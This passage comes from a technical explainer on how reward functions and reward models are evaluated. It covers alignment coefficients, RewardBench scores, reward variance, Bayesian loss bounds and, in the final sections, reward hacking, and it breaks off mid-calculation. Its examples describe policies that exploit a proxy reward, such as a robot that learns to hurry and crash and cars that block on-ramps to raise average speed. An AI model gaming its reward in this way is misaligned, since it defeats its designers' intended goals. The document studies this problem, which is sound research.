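The owner ranks the four policies careful, hurried, parked, crashing, and the proxy swaps the first two. That gives P = 5, Q = 1 and a coefficient of 4/6, or 0.67. Comparing only outcomes makes the proxy look better than it is, because the order of the outcomes does not depend on the size of the crash penalty. Only comparisons that involve a risk of crashing can show that the penalty is too mild.

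### Agreement and the best policy

Two rewards with the same coefficient can lead to very different results. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car with returns of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked, −50 for crashing and 4 for a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. A cautious person would rather leave the car parked than take the gamble, so one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and the coefficient is 0.67, as it was for the delivery robot. But safe driving comes first in both rankings, so a policy that optimises the reward does what the person wants. The delivery robot's wrong pair is at the top of the ranking, so the owner loses 6 per trip.

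A low coefficient can be equally misleading. A reward that ranks careful driving first, then crashing, staying parked and hurried driving, has three concordant pairs and three discordant ones, so its coefficient is 0. Its best policy still has no regret.

The coefficient weights all pairs equally, whereas the result of full optimisation depends on which trajectory ranks first. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, so a reward that swaps only the best two still scores 64/66, or 0.97. Trajectories outside the sample have no effect on the coefficient. If the sample omits the hurried policy, the proxy scores a perfect 1 on the other three. High agreement on sampled trajectories therefore does not guarantee that the reward has the right optimum. Muslimani and colleagues see an advantage in scoring the whole ranking when an agent learns while in use, because its behaviour before it reaches the optimum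 matters too.

### When shaping leaves the score unchanged

Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if both members of each pair start from the same state, or from the same probability distribution over states. In the earlier bridge example, a delivery from the depot has a return of 9 with or without shaping. Shaping lowers the return of a delivery that starts on the bridge from 10 to 5, because the bridge has a potential of 5. This reverses the order of the two trips, although the best policy stays the same.

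Muslimani and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient when trajectories continue indefinitely. Short clips need more care, because the potential of a clip's last state may not cancel. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the coefficient unchanged, as does adding a constant to every step of endless trajectories. If trajectories vary in length, adding a positive constant favours the longer ones.

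### Tests with reward designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid world where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty and is scored by the number of steps it spends without hunger. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the disagreements was added. The abstract reports a 41% improvement, which is relative; the gain was about 30 percentage points. The abstract also reports that 82% of participants preferred having the metric, but in the detailed results, 82% (nine people) is the share who found the information in the versions with the coefficient most useful.

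The choices were easy for anyone who could see the coefficient. In 11 of the 12 listed pairs, agents trained with the worse reward scored below 2, while those trained with the better one scored about 30 to 52. The "expert" ranking came from the same task score that the researchers used to judge the agents, so the study did not test rankings from a real expert. Participants were faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

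The ranking contained 12 trajectories from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores, so that their behaviour varied. To check whether 12 were enough, the researchers scored 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tried a harder task with 11 practitioners, who tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, and five saw only the two returns for each pair. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the first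 group and 20% in the second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. One complete success and four complete failures would produce the second group's mean and standard error.

### Training a reward on the coefficient

Participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights more than 40 times on average, with or without the coefficient. The same paper therefore proposes learning the weights automatically. The coefficient itself is a count, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it where it was and gives a learning algorithm nothing to follow. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth function:

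$$\tilde\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau^{(1)}) - G(\tau^{(2)}))\big)\right]$$

Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second, G is the return, and α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference in return. As α grows, each pair's contribution approaches +1 or −1, and the formula approaches the original coefficient for data without ties. Training minimises 1 minus this score.

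The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is cross-entropy, the loss that fits the Bradley-Terry model. The two differ most on labels that strongly contradict the current reward. If the returns differ by 5 in the wrong direction, cross-entropy corrects the reward at 99% of its maximum strength, while Soft-TAC with α = 1 corrects it at 0.02% of its own maximum. Soft-TAC's weak correction helps if the label is a mistake, but it leaves a badly wrong reward almost unchanged if the label is right.

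The paper also proves that label noise does not change which reward scores best when α is very large, provided that people answer each question correctly more often than not. If they answer a question wrongly with probability η, the expected contribution of that pair is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so it shrinks but keeps its sign. The proof assumes that some available reward orders every pair correctly. Without such a reward, noise that varies between pairs could change which reward scores best.

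In the standard benchmarks, Soft-TAC did slightly better than cross-entropy, but none of the differences in the main performance measure was statistically significant:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

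Both learned rewards fell well short of the environment's own. The results were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers used 1,429 preferences for faster laps to learn a single weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set this weight to 7.0 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5. The resulting agents averaged laps of 271 and 278 seconds respectively, a significant difference. However, the preference labels came from lap times, not people's judgements.

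### Predicting which agent people will prefer

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) used the coefficient to avoid compute-intensive training runs. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system discarded the five with the lowest coefficients and trained agents on the rest. A vision-language model, which can process video frames as well as text, then compared the trained agents in pairs. The system used the model's preferences from these comparisons to score the next round's reward functions.

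The researchers later tested whether a higher coefficient predicted which of two trained agents the vision-language model would prefer. Its predictions were clearly better than chance only when it was calculated from about 100 comparisons. Each run of the system had collected at most 40, so they conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results. They also drew the smaller datasets from the same 400 preferences that they used for the test, which may have made the coefficient seem more predictive than it was.

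Sampling error alone makes small datasets unreliable. If there are no ties, a reward that agrees with 75% of all possible comparisons has a true coefficient of 0.5. An estimate of that coefficient has a standard error of 0.27 with 10 independent comparisons and 0.09 with 100. The Hungry-Thirsty result with 12 trajectories is consistent with this, because a full ranking of 12 trajectories supplies 66 comparisons. That test also checked only whether a small sample gave similar coefficients to a large one, which is easier than predicting the outcome of training.

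Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the coefficient as their main measure instead of the return of a trained policy. They do so partly because training takes a lot of computation in their simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, and finding an optimal policy there is intractable. They also want to know how a reward ranks all trajectories, not only those it ranks highest. Their method, EARS, has language models propose reward features and then learns the weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. In one insulin task, where a language model supplied the preferences from a realistic written description of the goals, EARS reached a coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description.

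The cost argument is sound, but the measure does not test the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. The 500 evaluation trajectories came from a policy at various stages of training on the true reward. They may omit behaviour that an agent would discover by exploiting errors in the learned reward, as random and expert coverage did with the Mirage reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to produce aligned rewards, not rewards that can train policies. Anyone who plans to train on such a reward still has to check the resulting policy.

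### Pairwise accuracy in language models

For language models, a reward model scores a response y to a prompt x, and developers usually evaluate it by pairwise accuracy. This is the share of response pairs that the reward model r orders as the intended reward R\* does:

$$\text{acc} = P\left[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(R^*(x,y) - R^*(x,y'))\right]$$

In practice, human preferences or verified answers stand in for R\*. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a coefficient of 0.67 corresponds to an accuracy of 83%. Breaking a tie lowers accuracy more than it lowers the coefficient, because accuracy counts it as a full error. The delivery robot's proxy therefore has an accuracy of 83% for both the outcomes and the policies.

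*RewardBench* (2024) established the common format, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and covered chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using one right response and three wrong ones in most domains. A reward model succeeds on such a prompt only if it gives the right response the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. A model that scores the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would succeed on 73% of these prompts if its errors were independent.

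| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Correct answer | Majority vote, then manual checks |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | Rubrics and manual checks |
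| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual question | Manual checks of the method, not of each item |
| Ties | 102 | One of several equally good answers | Manual checks |

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The researchers checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations, because a reward model that had seen the shared questions could do well on both the benchmark and a later test. People wrote some of the responses, and 20 language models generated the rest. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

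Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. The delivery robot's proxy would pass this test because it scores the two acceptable deliveries 12 and 10 and idling 0. The gap between the deliveries is only 2, compared with 10 between the lower-scored delivery and idling, but it is part of the reason hurried driving comes out best.

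In the 2025 results, the best reward model averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. The benchmark is still used, but not always in full. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because its method has a judge pick one best response. It also sets aside 100 cases from each remaining domain to develop that method. Scores from such a subset are not directly comparable with the published averages.

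### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how the reward model will perform in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues tested the newer benchmark on two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. They had one model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests in subjects such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average test result. The match is close partly because both tasks require picking the best of several responses.

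The link between benchmark scores and results was much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. But where the reward model suited the policy, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies. These policies matched a model trained on the same kind of preference data without a separate reward model.

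Policies performed much worse when they and the reward model had been built from different starting models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. They also performed worse when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model, instead of downloading the top-scoring model. They measured policy quality as the average score on nine automated tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about qualities that such tests miss.

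### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy may fail to predict training results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but learning also depends on the gaps between them. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the spread of scores over responses that the current policy is likely to give:

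$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

If likely responses all score about the same, training has little reason to favour any of them. Suppose two reward models score the delivery robot's four policies as though they were four possible responses:

| Reward model | Careful | Hurried | Parked | Crashing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | −0.9 | −1 | 100% |
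| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 83% |

If a robot initially drives carefully half the time and hurriedly the other half, its reward variance is 0.000025 under A and 0.25 under B. Training shifts the robot towards careful driving in proportion to the gap between the scores for the two styles, so the effect is 100 times weaker under A. B wrongly scores crashing above parking, but this has little effect on a robot that does neither. Rescaling A to the same range as other reward models would not help much, because its range is already wide and its scores for careful and hurried driving are close together.

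Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for both the intended reward and the proxy. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the intended reward arbitrarily slowly, while one that gets nearly every pair wrong improves it faster. This second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than the ground-truth reward.

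The best reward model also depends on the policy. If the delivery robot instead starts by splitting its trips between careful driving and crashing, the variance is 1 under A and 0.56 under B. This dependence may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that reward models worked best with related policies, though they did not test whether variance was the cause.

Reward variance affects how quickly a policy learns, but not whether it learns the right thing. A reward model that strongly prefers bad responses also has high variance, and low accuracy makes reward hacking more likely. Evaluators therefore need to measure both variance and accuracy, using responses from the policy they intend to train.

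### Judges who disagree or cannot tell

All these scores use human answers as the standard, but people often disagree. In the Gran Turismo study, human judges who compared the same pair of racing agents agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. If the split in opinion were the same for every pair, 88% of people would side with the majority on each one. A reward that always matched the majority would then agree with a randomly chosen judge on 88% of pairs, which gives a coefficient of about 0.76. A coefficient below 1 may therefore reflect disagreement among the judges as well as faults in the reward.

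People can also disagree because their values differ. Suppose three people rank the careful, hurried and parked policies: the owner, the customer who loses little in a crash, and the pedestrian who gets no parcel. The proxy's coefficient is 0.33 for the owner's ranking, 1 for the customer's and −0.82 for the pedestrian's. Pooling their nine comparisons gives 0.24, which represents none of the three and hides the proxy's strong disagreement with the pedestrian. For Reacher and Hopper, Muslimani and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each annotator and leave reconciling them to future work.

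RewardBench 2 mostly avoids contested questions. Malik and colleagues chose to test correctness rather than human preferences because preferences are subjective, and they built the safety questions conservatively where users might disagree. This makes the labels more reliable, but a high score gives little information about how a reward model handles disputed cases. Requiring two language models to agree on factual labels removes some errors, but not those that both models make.

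People may also agree with each other and still be wrong about the outcome. A judge who watches five of the hurried robot's trips has a 59% chance of seeing no crash. If the judge then rates hurried and careful driving as equally good, the proxy's coefficient over the four policies rises from 0.67 to 0.91. Showing equally short samples to more judges would not reliably correct this, because many of them would miss the crashes too. The evaluator has to show judges enough trips to include the rare failures, or tell them the crash rate.

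Muslimani and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that the coefficient can mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. The vision-language model used as an automated judge in the Gran Turismo study agreed with people 74% of the time when it had both video and driving data, but only 63% with video alone. EARS relies on judgements of trajectories that nobody has observed, some of which may be physically impossible. These trajectories are described only by totals, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let the trajectories in each pair differ in at most two features, which they expect to make the choice easier. The preferences in their experiments came from a known reward function or a language model, so the results do not show whether human stakeholders can judge such trajectories meaningfully.

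## Bounds on policy loss when the intended reward is uncertain

An evaluator who is unsure of the intended reward can list the plausible ones, compute the policy's regret under each, and weight the results by how likely each reward is. Suppose the evaluator knows that the delivery robot's owner values both kinds of delivery at 10, but doesn't know how bad a crash is. Careful driving never crashes and always earns 10, so it is the best policy however bad a crash is.

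| Crash value | Probability | Return of hurried policy | Loss of hurried policy | Loss of parked policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| −50 | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| −200 | 0.1 | −11 | 21 | 10 |

The hurried policy's mean loss is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 21 = 4.8. An evaluator who worries about bad cases can report a high quantile of the loss Z instead, which people in finance call the value at risk:

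$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

The loss is at most 6 with probability 0.9, so the 90% value at risk is 6. At 95% it is 21.

The choice of statistic can reverse a decision. Hurrying has a lower mean loss than parking (4.8 against 10) and a lower 90% quantile (6 against 10), but a higher 95% quantile (21 against 10). A quantile also does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If the worst crash value were −2,000, the largest loss would be 201, but the 90% quantile, or value at risk, would still be 6. The conditional value at risk, which here is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases, would rise from 21 to 201.

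Averaging the candidate rewards first and then computing a single regret gives the correct mean regret only when one policy is best under all of them, as careful driving is under the three rewards here. Suppose instead that the owner is equally likely to want parcels at the front door or the back, and the reward is 10 for the right door and 0 for the wrong one. Both doors are then worth 5 on average, so a robot that always uses the front door has no regret under the average reward, but its mean regret across the two candidates is 5.

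### Sampling rewards from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get the probabilities from demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a prior distribution over reward weights and update it on the demonstrations with Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior distribution.
2. Draw sample rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability.
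3. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and compute the loss of the policy under test.
4. Sort the losses and read off a high quantile.

The probability of the demonstrations under a given reward is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, which come from the noisily rational model with reliability β. With β = 0.5, a driver who values a crash at −5 drives carefully on 68% of trips, compared with 95% for a driver who values it at −50 and 99% at −200. Ten careful trips therefore change the probabilities of these three values from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.04, 0.62 and 0.34. The 90% value at risk of hurrying rises from 6 to 21, because consistent care is evidence that the driver fears crashes.

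Behaviour does not reveal the scale of a reward, so Brown and Niekum rescale every sample so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. This can hide important differences in loss. For the delivery robot's three crash values, the absolute weights add up to 15, 60 and 210, and dividing the losses of 1.5, 6 and 21 by these totals gives 0.1 every time. If the evaluator knows that a delivery is always worth 10, it is better to fix that number and let the crash value vary.

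### The worst case over all rewards

A simpler bound skips the posterior and looks for the worst possible reward. If the absolute weights add up to 1, the largest possible loss relative to the demonstrator is the largest gap in any single expected feature:

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_1 = 1} w^\top(\mu^* - \mu^\pi) = \lVert \mu^* - \mu^\pi \rVert_\infty$$

Here μ* and μ^π are the expected feature counts of the demonstrator and the policy under test. Between careful and hurried driving, these counts differ by 0.1 for delivery, 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for crashes. The bound is therefore 0.9, which is nine times the loss under any of the three candidate rewards. It is the loss for a hypothetical owner who cares only about avoiding speed. The bound is 1 for both parking and crashing, so it does not distinguish between them.

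The bound holds for every reward that is linear in the features, provided that the demonstrator is optimal and the evaluator knows the demonstrator's feature counts exactly. The price is that implausible rewards count as much as plausible ones. Brown and Niekum compared the two approaches in a driving simulator, using one demonstration that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bound on 95% value at risk |
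|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy favors one lane, which makes it differ most from the demonstration. Cars occupy a lane at every step but collide only occasionally, so lane features dominate the feature counts. The value-at-risk bound ranks all three policies correctly.

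### Allowing for a finite sample

A quantile estimated from a sample may be too low by chance. Each sampled loss falls below the true α-quantile with probability α. The kth smallest of N losses is therefore high enough as long as no more than k − 1 of the losses fall below the quantile, which has probability

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

With 100 samples, an evaluator who wants an upper bound on the 95% quantile of policy loss with 95% confidence needs to use the 99th smallest loss. It is at or above the true quantile with 96% confidence, compared with 88% for the 98th smallest and 38% for the 95th. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss does not give 95% confidence.

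The formula in the main text of the paper by Trinh and colleagues gives 98 for this case. Its subscripts start at 0, so item 98 is probably the 99th smallest loss. The pseudocode in the appendix, which uses a normal approximation, gives 99. Anyone who uses the main formula but counts from 1 would get 88% confidence instead of 95%.

The 95% quantile describes uncertainty about the reward, while the 95% confidence level covers sampling error in estimating that quantile. Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error. The calculation assumes independent samples, but neighbouring steps of a random walk are similar, so Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th step.

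### Tightness and accuracy

A bound is accurate if it rarely falls below the true loss, and tight if it is not far above it. Brown and Niekum measured both in 200 random grid worlds, testing policies that an earlier learning algorithm had produced. The figures for value at risk are the average excess over the true loss:

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of worlds where it held |
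|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Earlier theoretical bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Policy loss in these worlds cannot exceed 20, because rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The theoretical bound is therefore uninformative at all three sample sizes. Reducing it to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations.

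The experiment matched the method's assumptions. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior over a set of weights and drew the true weights at random from that set. They also set the algorithm to assume near-perfect demonstrations and gave it demonstrations of that quality. They left other priors to future work.

### Knowing when to stop asking

A robot that learns from demonstrations can use the bound to decide whether it needs more of them. Trinh and colleagues have the robot update its posterior after each demonstration, find the best policy for the most probable reward, and stop asking once

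$$\nu_\alpha(\text{normalised regret}) \le \varepsilon$$

The normalised loss divides the raw loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one. The hurried policy's normalised losses are 0.23, 0.32 and 0.35, so with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.95, a robot that planned to hurry would keep asking. With ε = 0.4 it would stop, despite a 10% chance that the raw loss is 21. A robot that planned to drive carefully could stop at once, since its loss is zero under all three rewards, even though it does not know how bad a crash is. The rule certifies a policy, so passing it is only weak evidence that the robot has learned the reward.

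Trinh and colleagues compared their regret rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations with two alternatives in four simulated environments. One stopped when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stopped when the policy matched a held-out set of demonstrations. The regret rule identified the right moment to stop significantly more accurately than the first alternative and about as accurately as the second, and it needed significantly fewer demonstrations than the second. In environments with few distinct states, waiting for the policy to settle took even fewer demonstrations, but a settled policy can be bad if the demonstrations all taught the robot the same thing.

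In a study with 11 participants and ε = 0.3, the robot stopped after receiving demonstrations in 22% of a grid world's states, compared with 45% and 64% for the alternatives. Participants rated its policy 4.31 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.47 and 4.00, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 14% of their demonstrations in the grid world were suboptimal. In simulation, the robot stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

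The single-check calculation leaves out the added risk of repeated checking. Each check may have a 5% chance of an unlucky sample that puts the bound too low, so a robot that checks after every demonstration has many chances to stop by mistake. Drawing more samples at each check reduces this risk.

Trinh and colleagues also propose a rule based on percentage improvement over a baseline policy, which is the gain in return divided by the baseline's return. This works only if the baseline's return is positive. For example, if a crash is worth −200, switching from hurried to careful driving raises the return from −11 to 10, but the formula gives a change of −191%.

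The same posterior can help the robot choose what to ask. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) compute the value at risk for each starting state, and the robot requests a demonstration from the state where it is highest. The robot stops asking when the highest value at risk falls below ε, much like the every-state rule for regret. For example, a robot that sees someone place a vase in the middle of a table cannot tell whether the person wanted the centre of the table or a spot beside a cup. Another demonstration with the objects rearranged distinguishes the two. In a grid world with few informative states, random queries took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

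### Bayesian REX and image-based tasks

Brown and Niekum's method must find a new best policy for every reward it samples. In an Atari video game, where the agent sees only the screen, a single sample would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX (Reward Extrapolation), which avoids this search.

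They replace the model of how a demonstrator acts with the Bradley-Terry model of how people rank trajectories, so the likelihood of a reward depends only on the returns of trajectories already in the data. A neural network first learns to turn each screen into 64 features, partly from the rankings and partly from tasks such as predicting the next screen. The researchers then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of its features. To evaluate a policy, they run it to estimate its expected features Φ_π and multiply:

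$$\text{returns under } N \text{ sampled rewards} = W\Phi_\pi$$

Each row of W holds one sampled set of weights. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

The saving comes at a cost. Bayesian REX bounds the policy's return from below and does not bound its regret, because regret would again require the best policy for every sample. The researchers report the 5% quantile of the return, in the arbitrary units of the learned reward. They tested partly trained agents, of which A was the weakest and D the strongest, and an idle policy that never does anything useful:

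| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5% quantile | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy has the highest mean, and its flaw is visible only in the 5% quantile. The game runs for nearly 100,000 steps when nobody plays, so the mean is about 0.001 per step and the 5% quantile about −0.016. The rankings leave the value of an idle step uncertain, and that uncertainty adds up over so many steps.

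The quantile was much less reliable in Breakout, where it ranked the idle policy above A and the best policy last. The demonstrations scored no higher than 32, so they contained no evidence about whether hitting the upper layers of bricks was good. Brown and colleagues then added one trajectory from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them. The quantiles changed to 289.1 for the best policy and −13.5 for the idle policy, which is the right order, but this correction required someone to notice the two policies and judge them correctly.

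### Newer methods and calibration

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL; Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the calculation differently. QVIRL learns a distribution over the values of actions, then recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action. This takes one step, whereas finding the best policy for a reward requires planning or training. QVIRL can learn from raw pixels, and it played Pong and Space Invaders about as well as a strong method that doesn't learn a distribution.

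The QVIRL evaluation also covered calibration, which earlier work had largely neglected. A 90% interval for the reward of a state should contain the true reward 90% of the time. In 100 random grid worlds, the intervals did so 88.8% of the time with slow but accurate sampling, 90.1% with QVIRL, and 52.1% with AVRIL, an older fast method. A loss bound built on AVRIL's samples could therefore be far too optimistic. The simulated experts followed the noisily rational model exactly. The test covered only small grids, where accurate sampling is feasible, so calibration on Atari remains unknown.

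The grid worlds also show how a cautious score can penalise good behaviour. On a scale where a random policy earns 0 and the best policy 100 under the true reward, the best policy averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of sampled rewards. A policy that QVIRL optimised for these cases averaged 49.7. The best policy entered states that the demonstrations had not covered, much as the best Breakout agent hit bricks that nobody had hit before. A low score may therefore mean that a policy is unfamiliar, and more feedback can settle whether it is bad.

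Other recent work uses reward uncertainty during training. *UBP2* (2026) trains several reward models and asks people about trajectories on which the models disagree, but the agent follows the learned reward once the feedback budget runs out. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where annotators disagree. Neither method bounds the trained policy's loss, and annotator disagreement does not reveal mistakes that the annotators share.

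### When the posterior is wrong

The bounds depend on every assumption behind the posterior, including the prior. A perfectly reliable driver drives carefully whether the reward for a crash is −5, −50 or −200, so demonstrations from that driver leave the prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 unchanged. If the evaluator had initially given −200 a probability of 0.04 and added the difference to −50, the 95% value at risk would be 6 instead of 21. Demonstrations on the same street could not show which prior was better.

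An error in the assumed reliability β can be worse, because it makes the bound both tighter and wrong. Suppose a driver values a crash at −50, has a true reliability of 0.5, and hurries on one trip in 20, about as often as the model predicts. An evaluator who uses β = 0.5 assigns 98% probability to a crash value of −50 and reports a 95% value at risk of 6, which is correct. An evaluator who uses β = 5 considers a slip so improbable that they infer from the single hurried trip that crashes hardly matter to the driver. They become almost certain that the crash value is −5 and report a value at risk of 1.5.

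Brown and Niekum saw the same effect when their demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at 50 the bound often fell below the true loss. People also depart from the model in systematic ways, for example by looking only a few steps ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives more reason for hope, because the reward error in its experiments fell consistently as the human model improved.

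*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone. Before relying on the model, an evaluator could therefore give demonstrators a task with a stated reward, check whether the model predicts their choices, and estimate β from the result.

A missing feature, such as the one for flower beds, is harder to detect. Suppose the robot's careful route crosses a flower bed on half of its trips, which lowers the true reward by 20 each time, and an otherwise equally good route avoids it. The robot's regret averages 10 per trip, but the sampled rewards all lack that feature and give a regret of 0, so the value at risk is 0 at any level.

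## What happens to intended return when a proxy reward is optimised

A developer who can score at least some behaviour by the intended reward can periodically record the policy's average proxy and intended returns and plot both against optimisation effort. Effort may be measured by the number of training steps or by how far the policy has moved from where it began. If the proxy is a good guide at first, the two curves rise together. Later, the intended return may level off or fall while the proxy return continues to rise.

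Suppose the delivery robot initially delivers safely on 50% of trips, stays idle on 49% and crashes on 1%. Training first teaches it to drive carefully on every trip, then to hurry.

| Stage of training | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.95 | 4.5 |
| Always careful | 10 | 10 |
| Half careful, half hurried | 10.15 | 7 |
| Always hurried | 10.3 | 4 |

The two curves part once the robot drives carefully on every trip.

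### Hacking relative to a reference policy

A drop in intended return is not enough to define reward hacking. Training on the negative of the intended reward would also cause a drop, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches their goal for some familiar kind of behaviour, which a reference policy can represent. Their definition has two parts:

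- A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the intended reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
- Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less intended return than the reference policy.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The intended reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but a policy trained on speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

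For the delivery robot, take the starting policy above as the reference. Its rewards have standard deviations of 7.40 (intended) and 5.07 (proxy) and a covariance of 30.23, so

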